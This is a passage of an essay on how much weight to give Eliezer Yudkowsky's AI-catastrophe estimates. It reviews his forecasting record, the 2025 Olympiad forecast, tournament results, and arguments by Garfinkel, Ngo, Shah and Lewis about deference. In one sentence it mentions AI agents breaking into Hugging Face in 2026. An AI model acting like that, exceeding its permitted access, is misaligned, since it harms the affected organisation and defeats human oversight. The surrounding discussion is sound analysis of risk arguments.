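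One commenter, who put the chance of doom above 50%, answered that the arguments were tight and had never needed a sudden takeoff, and that Yudkowsky had probably been underconfident. Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky had listed rapid gains in capability as one of three premises in a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, and that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* spends two chapters on fast takeoff and the advantage it might give before it discusses an AI's goals. The commenter then agreed that a takeoff lasting between a week and ten years was a core premise, but thought that whether it took a week or a year made little difference to the basic argument.

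The speed of takeoff makes some difference to the probability of catastrophe, as the commenter partly acknowledged by saying that a year would allow more ways to reduce the danger. Someone who expects takeoff to last a week has to assume that nobody will have time to learn from failures, whereas several years might let people correct many of them. If Yudkowsky's 50% estimate depended on a takeoff lasting weeks, it was too high unless other arguments made up the difference. Nobody can check the estimate against events, because it had no deadline and the catastrophe could still happen.

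The fifth example concerns theorems about consistent choice, which some arguments for AI risk relied on heavily by the mid-2010s. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Someone could charge him a penny for each swap to a drink he prefers, and after three swaps he would have his original drink and three fewer pennies. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions, including never going round in circles like this, chooses as if maximising the average value of a numerical score, called a utility function. A "coherence argument" concludes that a very capable AI will behave like a maximiser, perhaps one that relentlessly pursues a goal, because it won't let others exploit it in this way. Yudkowsky put an argument of this kind at the start of an introductory talk in 2016.

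Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected that the theorem hardly restricts behaviour. If the score can depend on the whole history of the world, even a robot that only twitches maximises some score, namely one that rewards twitching. Richard Ngo and Eric Drexler raised similar objections. Garfinkel found them convincing and thought Yudkowsky had greatly overestimated the argument.

The reply in the thread was that Yudkowsky had never claimed the theorem was enough by itself. On this reading, his argument depends on competition. Systems that waste resources lose out to systems that don't, so successful ones will tend to pursue goals efficiently. This is a different and more plausible argument, but it is much less like a proof, and it leaves open how single-minded the winning systems would be. If Yudkowsky meant this all along, the example shows at most that he explained himself badly.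 Critics and defenders still disagree about the argument itself, so readers will count the example for or against him according to what they already think of his case.

### Whether he admitted his mistakes

Garfinkel's last complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken his failed forecasts into account. Yudkowsky had written about his early errors, but mainly about why he took so long to realise that AI was dangerous. Garfinkel couldn't find a passage in which Yudkowsky explained what being wrong about nanotechnology had taught him about forecasting extinction.

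A commenter produced something close to it, a dialogue in which Yudkowsky discusses his younger self as "a certain teenaged futurist". In 1999 he had predicted that AI would surpass people in 2020 and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. Yudkowsky writes that the futurist was "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed", but adds in his defence that almost nobody attached probabilities to such forecasts in 1999 and that he hadn't yet read the research on biased judgement. Another participant pointed out that Hanson had written about betting on scientific theories in 1990 and on prediction markets in 1996.

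Yudkowsky admitted he was wrong about the dates, but he drew a different lesson from the one Garfinkel wanted. In the same passage he mocks people who reach dates by the same bad reasoning and then put wide, serious-looking ranges around them to avoid embarrassment. He thinks a precise mistake teaches more than a vague one. That may be true for a student, who can learn from each error, but it is less reassuring to a reader who has to decide today whether an estimate of 95% should be 60%.

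The complaint also makes little sense for the disputed examples. Yudkowsky still believes in sudden takeoff and in his version of the coherence argument, so he has no mistake to admit there unless his critics are right. The commenter who made this point said Garfinkel could accuse Yudkowsky of being wrong or of hiding a change of mind, but not both.

### What Garfinkel corrected

After the discussion, Garfinkel explained how he had chosen the examples. A few years earlier he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and had formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage. He had planned to argue this, but realised that a fuller search might turn up successes and that he couldn't show the beliefs in his examples were Yudkowsky's main ones. He dropped the larger claim, kept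 the examples that had first come to mind and labelled them cherry-picked. He called it a significant oversight not to have told readers how he chose them.

He also thought he should have either dropped his conclusion about how far to trust Yudkowsky or defended it properly, because the post gives evidence of mistakes without weighing them against Yudkowsky's experience. On takeoff, he would have claimed only that very high confidence in a sudden one was unreasonable in the early and mid-2000s, when its supporters hadn't yet answered many possible objections. He would have added caveats to the coherence example or left it out.

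That leaves fewer than the original six examples. The nanotechnology and AGI forecasts clearly failed, though Yudkowsky was young when he made them. The 2008 scenario looks wrong about computing power and about a single small team, and its final jump remains untested. The rest depend on disputed arguments. Garfinkel still thought the list showed a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

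Several commenters thought a similar list could be made for anyone. One claimed to be able to write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism, and someone replied that this would be a good idea if done politely. Another argued that most people without such a list never made any big claims, because they hadn't come up with the important early ideas. This is partly right, since a researcher who waited until 2020 to form a view on AGI couldn't have been wrong about it in 2001. But the argument only explains why Yudkowsky has more failures on record than cautious people do. It doesn't show that his confident claims come true as often as his confidence implies, which anyone who adopts his probability needs to know.

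A different critic of Yudkowsky thought that none of this amounted to a track record. The critic argued that nobody should boast about predictions without dates, probabilities and clear rules for deciding who was right, because they leave too much room for interpretation. One of Yudkowsky's defenders agreed to apply this standard only if it also covered Garfinkel's examples, since a reader can't dismiss the vague successes and keep the vague failures. Yudkowsky has made the problem worse by often declining to name years, because he fears that any probability he puts into words will be worse than his intuition. The few forecasts he did state in numbers therefore matter more.

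### The Olympiad forecast

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano each estimated the chance that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win a gold medal, under the contestants' time limits, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. The question has since been settled. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day to solve them, and each problem is worth seven points. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano said 8% after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which is usually the sixth.

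Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in February 2022, Christiano proposed that Yudkowsky should get one "bit" of credit if he won. Yudkowsky's 16% was twice Christiano's 8%, so a reader who had trusted them equally would then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained much less, because his 92% was only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%.

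A reader objected that doubling was far too strong, given that neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano agreed, moved the proposal to a footnote, and said it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much either way.

In July 2025 the systems from Google and OpenAI each solved the first five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. The contest's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that results like these depend heavily on the conditions, such as how many attempts a system gets and who chooses the best one, and said he wouldn't comment on results whose method hadn't been disclosed beforehand.

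But the forecast didn't require that much detail. The prediction site Manifold had a question titled *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* Christiano had said there he would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI had answered enough of the 2025 problems correctly. The question resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and a commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed it.

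Christiano was right that AI would not solve the hardest problem. He had always been more confident of that than of his forecast that AI would not win gold, because he thought AI could easily win gold by luck if the middle problems happened to suit it in any one of four years. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that luck did play a large part, since the five problems that the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed. That makes the July 2025 result less surprising to someone who had been following AI that summer. Yudkowsky still won, because the two men were guessing in 2021 how far AI would have come by 2025.

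The win was still modest. Yudkowsky also thought it quite possible that no AI would do it, and 16% wasn't a very unusual estimate. One reader of Christiano's post believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a higher figure, and another gave 30%. Yudkowsky was warned that he would get more credit if he publicly raised his estimate, but Christiano settled on 16% after writing to him.

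The forecast also didn't bear much on the question the two men disagree about. Christiano wrote that it mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had little investment and hardly any earlier trend to extrapolate, so even a sudden success would be weak evidence about whether progress is gradual where many companies compete. But he did say in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from about 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

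Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything better to bet on. Yudkowsky named some events that he thought likelier in Christiano's view of the future than in his own, including the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends, and someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano was happy to bet on rapid growth, but they struggled to set terms, because Yudkowsky would usually win only when the world was too close to ending for him to collect. They found no event that they clearly disagreed about, that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, and that would be settled "before the end of days".

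### How other forecasters did

A newcomer who decides not to rely on Yudkowsky will probably rely on somebody else, so his record should be compared with theirs. The best evidence comes from the 2022 tournament of superforecasters and experts. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes how the participants did. The table gives the average probability that each group put on what happened in AI, on three tests of language models and at the Olympiad.

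| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Yudkowsky's 16% for the Olympiad was about seven times the superforecasters' figure and nearly twice the experts', even though they forecast at least seven months after he did and could have learned from what happened in between. Christiano's 8% was close to the experts' figure. On this one question, Yudkowsky did better than everyone a cautious reader would probably have trusted instead.

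All four outcomes depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to a single result than to four independent ones. That result favours the experts by a factor of nearly three. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the results together, and the experts' forecasts would make the four outcomes about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did.

The experts' advantage disappears when the other subjects are included. Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was too small to distinguish from chance. The experts were too hopeful about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed only 0.01 million tonnes that year, though the experts had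 expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast technological progress, and did better on AI because progress there was fast.

Individual forecasters in both groups also did worse than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, a large gain, which is a reason to prefer a group's estimate to any one member's.

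There's no comparable score for the moderates who write about when powerful AI will arrive. Suppose the economy-transforming AI that Cotra forecast in 2020 arrives in 2030. It will have taken ten years, when she expected about thirty. Yudkowsky's institute expected to build AGI about eight years after 2001, and it will have taken 29. Both forecasts would be wrong by a factor of three or more, in opposite directions. Yudkowsky's 1999 guess of 2020 would look much better, at 21 years against 31. The two weren't forecasting quite the same thing, and Cotra's date was a median, so she could have given 2030 a substantial chance. But a reader who switched from Yudkowsky to Open Philanthropy for more reliable dates would not obviously have got them. Cotra's forecast of training costs has held up better, since spending has risen much faster than the superforecasters foresaw.

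### Progress and extinction are different forecasts

Even if Yudkowsky is better than most people at judging how fast AI will improve, readers might have little reason to believe him about extinction. Forecasts of test scores, medals and training costs are relevant to how soon powerful AI will arrive, but barely relevant to the chance that it ends in disaster.

Two people might both think there's a 50% chance that AI far more capable than humans will arrive by 2040. One thinks such AI would have a 10% chance of causing catastrophe and the other 95%, so their overall estimates are 5% and 47.5%. If AI then improves quickly and both raise the chance of arrival to 90%, their estimates rise to 9% and 85.5%. They are now further apart, even though they responded to the same progress in the same way. That progress doesn't show which of them is right about the danger.

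The tournament gives some evidence that accuracy on short-term questions and judgement of long-term risk are only loosely related, if at all. The organisers compared each participant's accuracy on the questions that had been settled with the chances that person gave to disasters by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants weren't noticeably more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. This test covered every subject, including hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so it could have missed a link confined to AI. The experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions and also gave a higher risk of extinction from AI, but their median of 3% is far below Yudkowsky's estimate.

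One correct forecast about AI progress can make a person's forecast of catastrophe seem more reliable than it is. Mikhail Samin, who commented on the Olympiad result, said he had bet in 2023 that AI was more than 70% likely to win gold by 2027, and complained that the betting markets had been far too low. He said he was also more than 70% confident that AI would literally kill everyone. The first forecast was good, and perhaps it justifies taking the second a little more seriously, because someone who has thought carefully about AI may have thought carefully about its dangers too. But a person can be right about the medal because he expects rapid progress in general, and many people who expect rapid progress think it will go well.

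Yudkowsky also lacks the feedback that makes forecasters reliable. Superforecasters became good at short-range questions partly by making hundreds of predictions and seeing which ones came true, but no one has been able to test a prediction that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Smaller failures give some clues. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did the kind of thing Yudkowsky had long warned about, but Christiano and other moderates also expected AI systems to misbehave, so the event is little evidence for a 99% estimate of catastrophe over a 20% one.

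Yudkowsky's old nanotechnology forecast is in some ways better evidence than any forecast about a medal, because it was about whether a new technology would kill everyone and rested on a similar chain of reasoning, from sudden arrival to near-certain misuse to extinction. But it's a single case from when he was about twenty, and it failed at the first step, when the technology didn't arrive. AI is arriving, and the dispute is over the later steps, which were never tested in the nanotechnology case.

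## How much weight should a pioneer's estimate get?

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in advance, so a newcomer who wants to defer to Yudkowsky has to decide what else counts in his favour. The obvious candidate is that he was early, since he and Bostrom worked out most of the arguments that others now debate. In the discussion under *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel and the alignment researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah argued about how much this should count.

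### Being first and being reliable

Garfinkel argues that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. He originally wrote "a reasonable amount of time", which could put Yudkowsky level with a bright student who had read about AI for a summer. He then changed it to "a large amount", and in his later reflections he compared Yudkowsky with established alignment researchers and with the Open Philanthropy staff who investigated such questions.

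Ngo, the critic who had called the original rule transparently false, considered Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult subject. Garfinkel didn't dispute that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative, but he thought it was a separate question whether Yudkowsky's probabilities deserve unusual weight. The first person to take seriously the idea that covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge today of whether it did.

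He also separated influence from reliability. Suppose Yudkowsky had written everything he wrote but published none of it, and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads. Yudkowsky would have had no influence on the world, but his judgement would be just as reliable as it is now. Gratitude to him for starting a field is therefore no reason to adopt his estimate.

Being early can even be a warning sign, because overconfidence can make someone early. If a hundred people had looked at the same thin evidence about AI in 2000, the person who raised the alarm would probably have been the one who found it most convincing, and that person's estimate would tend to be too high even if the group's average was about right. Garfinkel adds that a pioneer may be attached to the theory, but he accepts that people should defer somewhat more to pioneers, other things being equal.

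So his rule depends on other things not being equal. He had judged that Yudkowsky's failed predictions at least cancelled out Yudkowsky's experience and originality, but he later conceded that readers could fairly call this claim "importantly under-supported". To support it, he needed to show that Yudkowsky's record is worse than the records of the researchers whose estimates he would weight equally. Six cherry-picked examples from Yudkowsky's career alone can't show that.

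### Correcting for overconfidence

Ngo argues that good new ideas are rarer than most effective altruists think, because once somebody has set out the arguments for AI risk, others find it hard to see how badly they would have done at inventing them. He therefore thinks people should lean towards the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than towards almost anyone else's. In his view, deferring on big questions is mainly useful for learning which ideas to take seriously, and the exact probabilities matter much less.

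He also thought that judging people by how overconfident they sound would penalise the wrong ones. Some people publish their independent impressions, while others publish all-things-considered views that they have moved towards everyone else's. The second group will look better calibrated. Readers who trust that group more as a result will be deferring to people who are themselves deferring, and will ignore whoever did the original thinking.

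Hinton's estimate is more than 50% before he defers to others and 10–20% after, which shows how large this effect can be. The lower figure is adjusted for other people's views and Yudkowsky's near-certainty is not, so part of the gap between them comes from how the two men report their beliefs. The rest remains because Hinton's independent impression is still well short of certainty.

The people in the thread who most wanted others to listen to Yudkowsky didn't support taking near-certainty from him on trust. Ngo didn't recommend copying Yudkowsky's probability, and he, Garfinkel and Shah all thought Yudkowsky overconfident. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had been the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk between about 2004 and 2014, but later decided that Bostrom was probably slightly better. This commenter advised people to move towards "we're probably doomed" but not to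 adopt a 99% chance of doom.

### Shah's orders of magnitude

Shah replied that Ngo's position might suit researchers looking for something new to work on, but that people who have to make decisions now need the numbers. Ngo had argued that even if Yudkowsky's probabilities were twice as high as they should be, the error would seldom change a grant decision, because everything else about the grant is so uncertain. Another participant objected that the most important grants often involve close trade-offs. In nuclear policy, for example, people can argue that any available strategy might lead to war or make a war worse.

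Shah thought the gap was far larger than a factor of two. It was he who had given the example of pandemic work, which keeps only a ten-thousandth of its value at 99.99% but more than half at his own estimate of under 50%. The two valuations differ by a factor of at least 5,000. He gave two further examples, in which he was guessing at Yudkowsky's views:

- If a newcomer read a representative set of existing alignment papers, Yudkowsky would give less than a 1% chance that this helped them become an effective researcher, and Shah would give more than 50%.
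- Yudkowsky might think that better health and project management would let him cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, and that everyone else in the field could cut it by only 0.01. An organisation to solve his health problems would then be 1,000 times as important as all other alignment work. Shah thought it 10 to 100 times less important than the other work, so they would differ by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

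Ngo thought the last guess uncharitable, and answered with a calculation. He assumed that the value of such an organisation depends mainly on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are right. Yudkowsky gives them 90%, say, and every other researcher gives them 10%, as Ngo did. Someone who treats Yudkowsky as just one more researcher will be close to 0.1. Someone who follows Ngo's advice halves Yudkowsky's 90% to correct for overconfidence, gives the result 30% of the weight and gives everyone else the remaining 70%:

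0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205

The organisation looks about twice as valuable as before, which Ngo considered a small difference.

Shah called this a crazy way to work out cost-effectiveness. If one person gives a 70% chance that the supporters of deworming pills for children are right and another gives 50%, Ngo's method makes their valuations of deworming differ by a factor of only 1.4. The method leaves out the size of the benefit, so it can never rate one action hundreds of times better than another. Shah also thought Ngo should compare the organisation with some other use of the money.

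His objection is right about rankings. Suppose that if Yudkowsky's view is correct, the organisation cuts the risk by 10 points and all other work cuts it by 0.01. If Shah's is correct, the organisation cuts it by 0.1 and the other work by 3. (The last two figures are only for illustration.) At a 10% chance that Yudkowsky is right, the organisation's expected reduction is about 1.1 points and the other work's is 2.7. At 20.5%, they are about 2.1 and 2.4. The organisation's value has roughly doubled, as Ngo calculated, and the two options are nearly level. Above about 22.5%, the organisation is the better choice. A modest change in how far someone trusts Yudkowsky can reverse the decision if the options were close to begin with.

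But Shah's very large ratios arise only for someone who adopts one view almost completely. If a funder gives 30% weight to Yudkowsky's 99.99% chance of doom and 70% to a 50% chance, her average is about 65%. Her pandemic work then keeps 35% of its value, compared with 50% if she had ignored Yudkowsky. To value that work a hundred times less than Shah does, she would have to give Yudkowsky about 99% of the weight.

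Much therefore depends on how followers defer. Ngo was advising careful people who would correct Yudkowsky's numbers and mix them with others. Shah pointed out that Garfinkel was probably writing for people who gave a lot of weight to Yudkowsky's view without correcting it, and said he would be inclined to do the same if he lacked expertise in AI. No survey has measured how many people defer without correcting.

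### Where Ngo and Shah converged

Shah realised that Ngo wasn't proposing to average probabilities. He restated the proposal as choosing a panel of people to defer to, weighting each by how good they seem, and spending money and time on what each recommends in proportion to that weight. Ngo accepted this summary, with changes. Shah agreed that this was a reasonable way to defer, and that most of his own calculations made little sense if people deferred like this.

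Ngo's main change was to base the weights, ideally, on how well a person's past advice would have worked out. For example, someone who correctly predicts that computing power will drive AI progress might give useless advice because they believe that nobody can affect the future.

They still disagreed about how to judge people. Each scored several kinds of evidence out of ten:

| Evidence about a person | How easy to judge (Shah) | How well it predicts useful advice (Shah) | How well it predicts useful advice (Ngo) |
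|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of stated beliefs | 5 | 3 | 2 for precise probabilities, 3 for being right about the direction |
| Coherence of the person's worldview | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| How well past advice would have worked | 1 | 7 | no score |

Ngo thought Yudkowsky's past advice was easy to judge, since it got people working on alignment much earlier. Shah agreed that the effect was probably good, but was unsure how much of it would have happened anyway, or whether Yudkowsky's forceful rhetoric had led people to work on the wrong problems. Shah also thought that nearly everyone who counts as an expert has a coherent view, and that many popular science books that are wrong present coherent views too. He seems right, since it is easier to recognise that a story about doom is consistent than that it is true, and newcomers are least able to tell the difference.

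They also never agreed on whether the weights matter much. Ngo expected advisers to use their influence on what they cared about most, so doubling Yudkowsky's weight would take little away from the others. Shah answered that everyone wants money and people, which are limited. If the community doubled Yudkowsky's weight from 10% to 20%, it would send twice as many newcomers to MIRI's fellowships and fewer to others. Garfinkel's post was about this weight, so his question still applies even if people stop averaging probabilities.

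### Combining advice instead of probabilities

Three weeks after Garfinkel's post, Ngo's *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022) set out the theory in full. He advises working out what to do under each worldview and then combining the recommendations, because averaging beliefs first can produce a conclusion that nobody holds.

His example is a student wondering whether to apply to MIT. One adviser thinks she will very likely get in and very likely regret going. Another thinks she has almost no chance but would love it there. With made-up figures of 90% and 10%, each adviser gives her a 9% chance of getting in and being happy. If she averages their answers to each question, she has a 50% chance of getting in and a 50% chance of being happy if she does, so her chance of both is 25%. Both advisers would tell her not to put much effort into the application, but the averaged figures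 make it look more worthwhile.

The same thing can happen with AI. One expert may think that superintelligence is near but fairly easy to align, and another that it is distant but almost certainly fatal. Someone who averages their views into a medium date and a medium danger will have an overall estimate that comes from neither expert's reasoning.

Ngo imagines the worldviews as delegates in a parliament. Each delegate gets more votes the more useful its advice has been, and uses them on the decisions it cares about most. Someone who gave Yudkowsky a fifth of the votes might spend a fifth of her budget as he recommends. She wouldn't need to adopt his p(doom) or calculate an all-things-considered probability. Ngo thinks people would then talk more about their own views, and members of a group would be less likely to defer to each other in circles.

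He acknowledges several difficulties. Two worldviews may conflict outright on a single important choice, although he thinks there is usually a compromise. People have much less evidence about how good someone's advice is than about how accurate their predictions are. The delegates also need to understand one another to bargain well, and the method was supposed to save that work.

The first difficulty is more serious for AI than Ngo allows. Yudkowsky now wants governments to ban anyone from building superintelligence, and a government can't adopt a fifth of a ban. It could prepare for one or require more safety testing, but he would think these measures much less than a fifth as good as a ban. Governments and voters also need some idea of the probability of catastrophe to judge whether so drastic a measure is justified.

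### The older dispute about modesty

Ngo names Garfinkel and Gregory Lewis as examples of people who take the approach he rejects.

The argument goes back to 2017, when Lewis and Yudkowsky published opposite answers within weeks of each other. Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that on virtually every question, people should give their own convictions no more weight than those of any other equally capable person.

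Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. After a long discussion, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. A bystander who knew only this would settle on 60%, and over thousands of trees he would do better than by always siding with either of them. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should also settle on 60%, since neither has any reason to think that the other is the one who is mistaken. When someone else knows much more, a person should set aside their own estimate, just as someone who can read an atomic clock should ignore a sundial.

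Lewis wants some people to keep thinking for themselves, because otherwise nobody would discover anything. He suggests that overconfident geniuses could look for new ideas while better-calibrated people judge how likely the ideas are to be true. This is very close to Garfinkel's distinction, but Lewis thanks Garfinkel for comments on the essay, so these may not be two independent opinions. Lewis compares successful contrarians to venture capitalists, whose bold guesses are right more often than chance but still usually wrong. When such a person attacks a consensus, Lewis would become less confident in the consensus without adopting the contrarian's view. A reader who applied this to AI would end up somewhat above the typical expert's estimate and a long way below Yudkowsky's.

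Lewis had also noticed the problem Garfinkel later described. He complained that effective altruists and rationalists were overconfident towards outside experts but showed "agreement approaching fawning obeisance to a small set of people" within their own community.

Yudkowsky attacked what he calls modest epistemology in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. His example in the chapter *Inadequacy and Modesty* is the Bank of Japan, whose policy some economics bloggers thought was plainly mistaken. The modest response is that the bank's professionals probably know something the bloggers don't. A commenter on LessWrong, where Lewis posts as Thrasymachus, didn't want readers to assume that Yudkowsky was arguing only against Lewis's strong version of modesty.

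Yudkowsky's main objection to modesty is that it makes people ignore evidence about themselves. Crackpots also think they reason well, so the modest person treats "I think I reason well" as no evidence at all, even if she has studied how people go wrong and practised avoiding it. By that standard, he argues, the first superintelligent AI ought to conclude that it is a patient in a psychiatric hospital, since everyone who has believed they were vastly more intelligent than other people has so far been wrong. He also asks why modest people don't believe in God, as most of humanity does.

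Lewis puts the probability that God exists at about 10%, because billions of believers didn't reach their belief independently and because people who already believe are more likely to become philosophers of religion. This is reasonable, but he had to judge how other people formed their beliefs, and he concedes that such judgements start to look like the personal reasoning that modesty was meant to replace. He also concedes that most philosophers who study disagreement reject views like his, so a consistently modest person should probably abandon modesty. He avoids this by exempting modesty from its own rule, which he admits is inelegant.

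Yudkowsky himself defers to some people. He once spent two months writing a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, even though his colleague Anna Salamon had heard his reasons and still advised him to improvise a lesson and see what happened. The script failed, and he learned to hesitate before disagreeing with her when she had understood his argument and wasn't persuaded. He shows similar deference to Bostrom, who recognised the importance of alignment three years before he did and then built a research institute that Yudkowsky had thought impossible in academia.

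Yudkowsky deferred to Salamon because he had seen her judge better than he had, not because of her reputation, which at the time was smaller than his on this subject. That is a good but demanding standard for trusting a pioneer. Very few newcomers have seen Yudkowsky judge better than they did on anything that bears on extinction.

Ngo's view was once closer to Lewis's. After reading Yudkowsky's book, he wrote *Epistemic modesty* (2017), and then found that Lewis had made very similar points a few days earlier.

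### Applying the rules to low estimates

A rule about deference is suspect if people use it only against estimates they dislike. Garfinkel's rule is even-handed in form because it gives everyone with enough experience the same weight. But his reasons for distrusting pioneers also apply to moderates. Hanson has defended gradual progress since before 2008, and Cotra and Carlsmith have each published a model they may be attached to. Garfinkel thinks people should discuss the track records of influential thinkers generally, but he examined only Yudkowsky's.

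Equal weight does not lead to Garfinkel's own estimate either. If nineteen experts say 5% and Yudkowsky says 99%, the average is nearly 10% but the median is 5%. A newcomer who weights experts equally still has to choose between the average and the median, and that choice can matter as much as Yudkowsky's weight.

Shah's argument about decisions applies to low estimates as well as high ones. Pandemic work loses its value as p(doom) approaches 100%, but the value of AI safety work is roughly proportional to p(doom), so it falls towards zero as p(doom) does. Someone who moves from the AI specialists' median of 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38% should value safety work about an eighth as much, but pandemic work almost the same. If it is dangerous to copy 99.99% from Yudkowsky, it is also dangerous to copy a fraction of a per cent from a forecaster, especially since such forecasters badly underestimated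 AI progress in the tournament.

Ngo's method probably favours high estimates. He gives weight to coherent worldviews with distinctive advice, and thinks little of a worldview that amounts to "don't believe extreme claims". He argues that such a worldview is usually right, but that a single miss could do more harm than all its successes did good. Someone who doubts AI catastrophe merely because most predictions of catastrophe fail would have little influence under his method. Hanson would have more, since he has a detailed rival account of how AI will develop.

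Yudkowsky warns in *Living in an Inadequate World* that a sloppy thinker will find experts "broken" wherever he looks, and that seeing the same thing everywhere amounts to blindness. He has concluded that the alignment field can't recognise progress and that money and social pressure distorted the moderate estimates. He may be right about both, but Lewis would ask how he knows that he is less biased than the people he criticises. If people should trust their own reasoning, then so should the blogger who studied Yudkowsky's arguments and arrived at 2.6%.

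The hardest part of Lewis's rule is deciding who the experts are. His example is somebody in the early 1940s asking whether a bomb could be many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, and the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Pessimists can liken ordinary machine learning researchers, who know today's systems well but haven't studied superintelligence, to the explosives specialists. Sceptics can answer that AI safety researchers are more like philosophers of religion, who are mostly believers because believers choose the subject. Lewis suggests asking whether people who move between the two groups tend to change their minds in one direction. Bengio and Hinton became more worried, but the superforecasters who spent two months with worried specialists barely changed their minds.

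## Ways to tell independent judgement from repetition

Lewis, Garfinkel and Ngo disagree about how to weigh experts' opinions, but all their rules work better when listeners know which opinions are independent. Listeners usually don't know this, because a researcher who says "30%" might have spent two years on the question or might be repeating a figure they heard from someone else. Several people have proposed ways to show the difference, some of which take no more than an extra sentence.

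### Saying whom you follow

The simplest proposal is in the title of Clarke (2022), *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. He suspected that only a small fraction of the people who gave a date for AGI had formed their own view, and that everything the community knew about timelines might stem from about ten people, a number he gave as an example. If so, people were wrongly treating one another's estimates as independent. He feared that this would make them too sure of their dates, and that the community would think the question more or less settled because its members kept hearing the same answers.

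Clarke asks people to say whom they are deferring to and how, and to ask others how they reached their views. In one of his sample answers, a person has put her own numbers into Ajeya Cotra's model after half an hour's thought and got 2030, but doesn't know the report well enough to say whether she accepts its assumptions. Another person follows Cotra, who seems to have thought about it most. A third has no view and doesn't know whom to follow. Clarke thinks discussions of p(doom) could benefit from the same habit. If ten people say 50% and eight of them name the same source, a listener knows that she has heard roughly three independent opinions.

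This only works if people know that they are deferring. Emrik, a commenter on Clarke's post, pointed out that someone who hears technical reasons for expecting AI soon may think she is weighing them when she is using them as an excuse to trust the speaker. Clarke replied that he had often done this himself. Emrik also gave an example of the honesty Clarke was asking for. When Emrik read Yudkowsky's essays in 2014 and 2015, the case for worrying about unfriendly AI seemed to make sense, but Emrik was "mostly deferring to Eliezer" because he was so much smarter on these subjects. This is the process Garfinkel described, and anyone who had asked Emrik about the arguments at the time might not have noticed the deference.

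People may also refuse to say whom they defer to. Another commenter, Evan Gaensbauer, had spent a year asking people this about timelines, and mostly got no reply. In 2018 more than a dozen people had told Gaensbauer that AI would soon pass a certain threshold, because smart people they trusted said so. Gaensbauer spoke to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from others, and eventually traced the opinions to one source, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The forecast came true about a year later.

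Clarke's rule also wouldn't reveal whom people react against. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller calls this "anti-deference". If the AI critic Gary Marcus argues that present methods can't lead to AGI, people who distrust him may become more confident that those methods can. They wouldn't name Marcus as a source, although he has changed their estimates.

### Showing which part is your own

TsviBT, who regretted choosing his research topic mainly because of Yudkowsky, gives a longer list of remedies in *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025). He assumes everyone has to defer on most questions and wants people to do it openly.

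TsviBT's most useful advice on estimates is that people who adjust a probability to allow for others' opinions should also report the probability they started with. Hinton and lukeprog have both done roughly this. A listener can then combine the original figures without counting anyone's opinion twice. TsviBT also suggests that people say exactly what they have judged for themselves. Someone might say that alignment is hard according to all the experts whose writing on AI makes sense to her, but that she hasn't tried it herself. She has judged only whose writing makes sense, which is worth something, but much less than a second expert's opinion.

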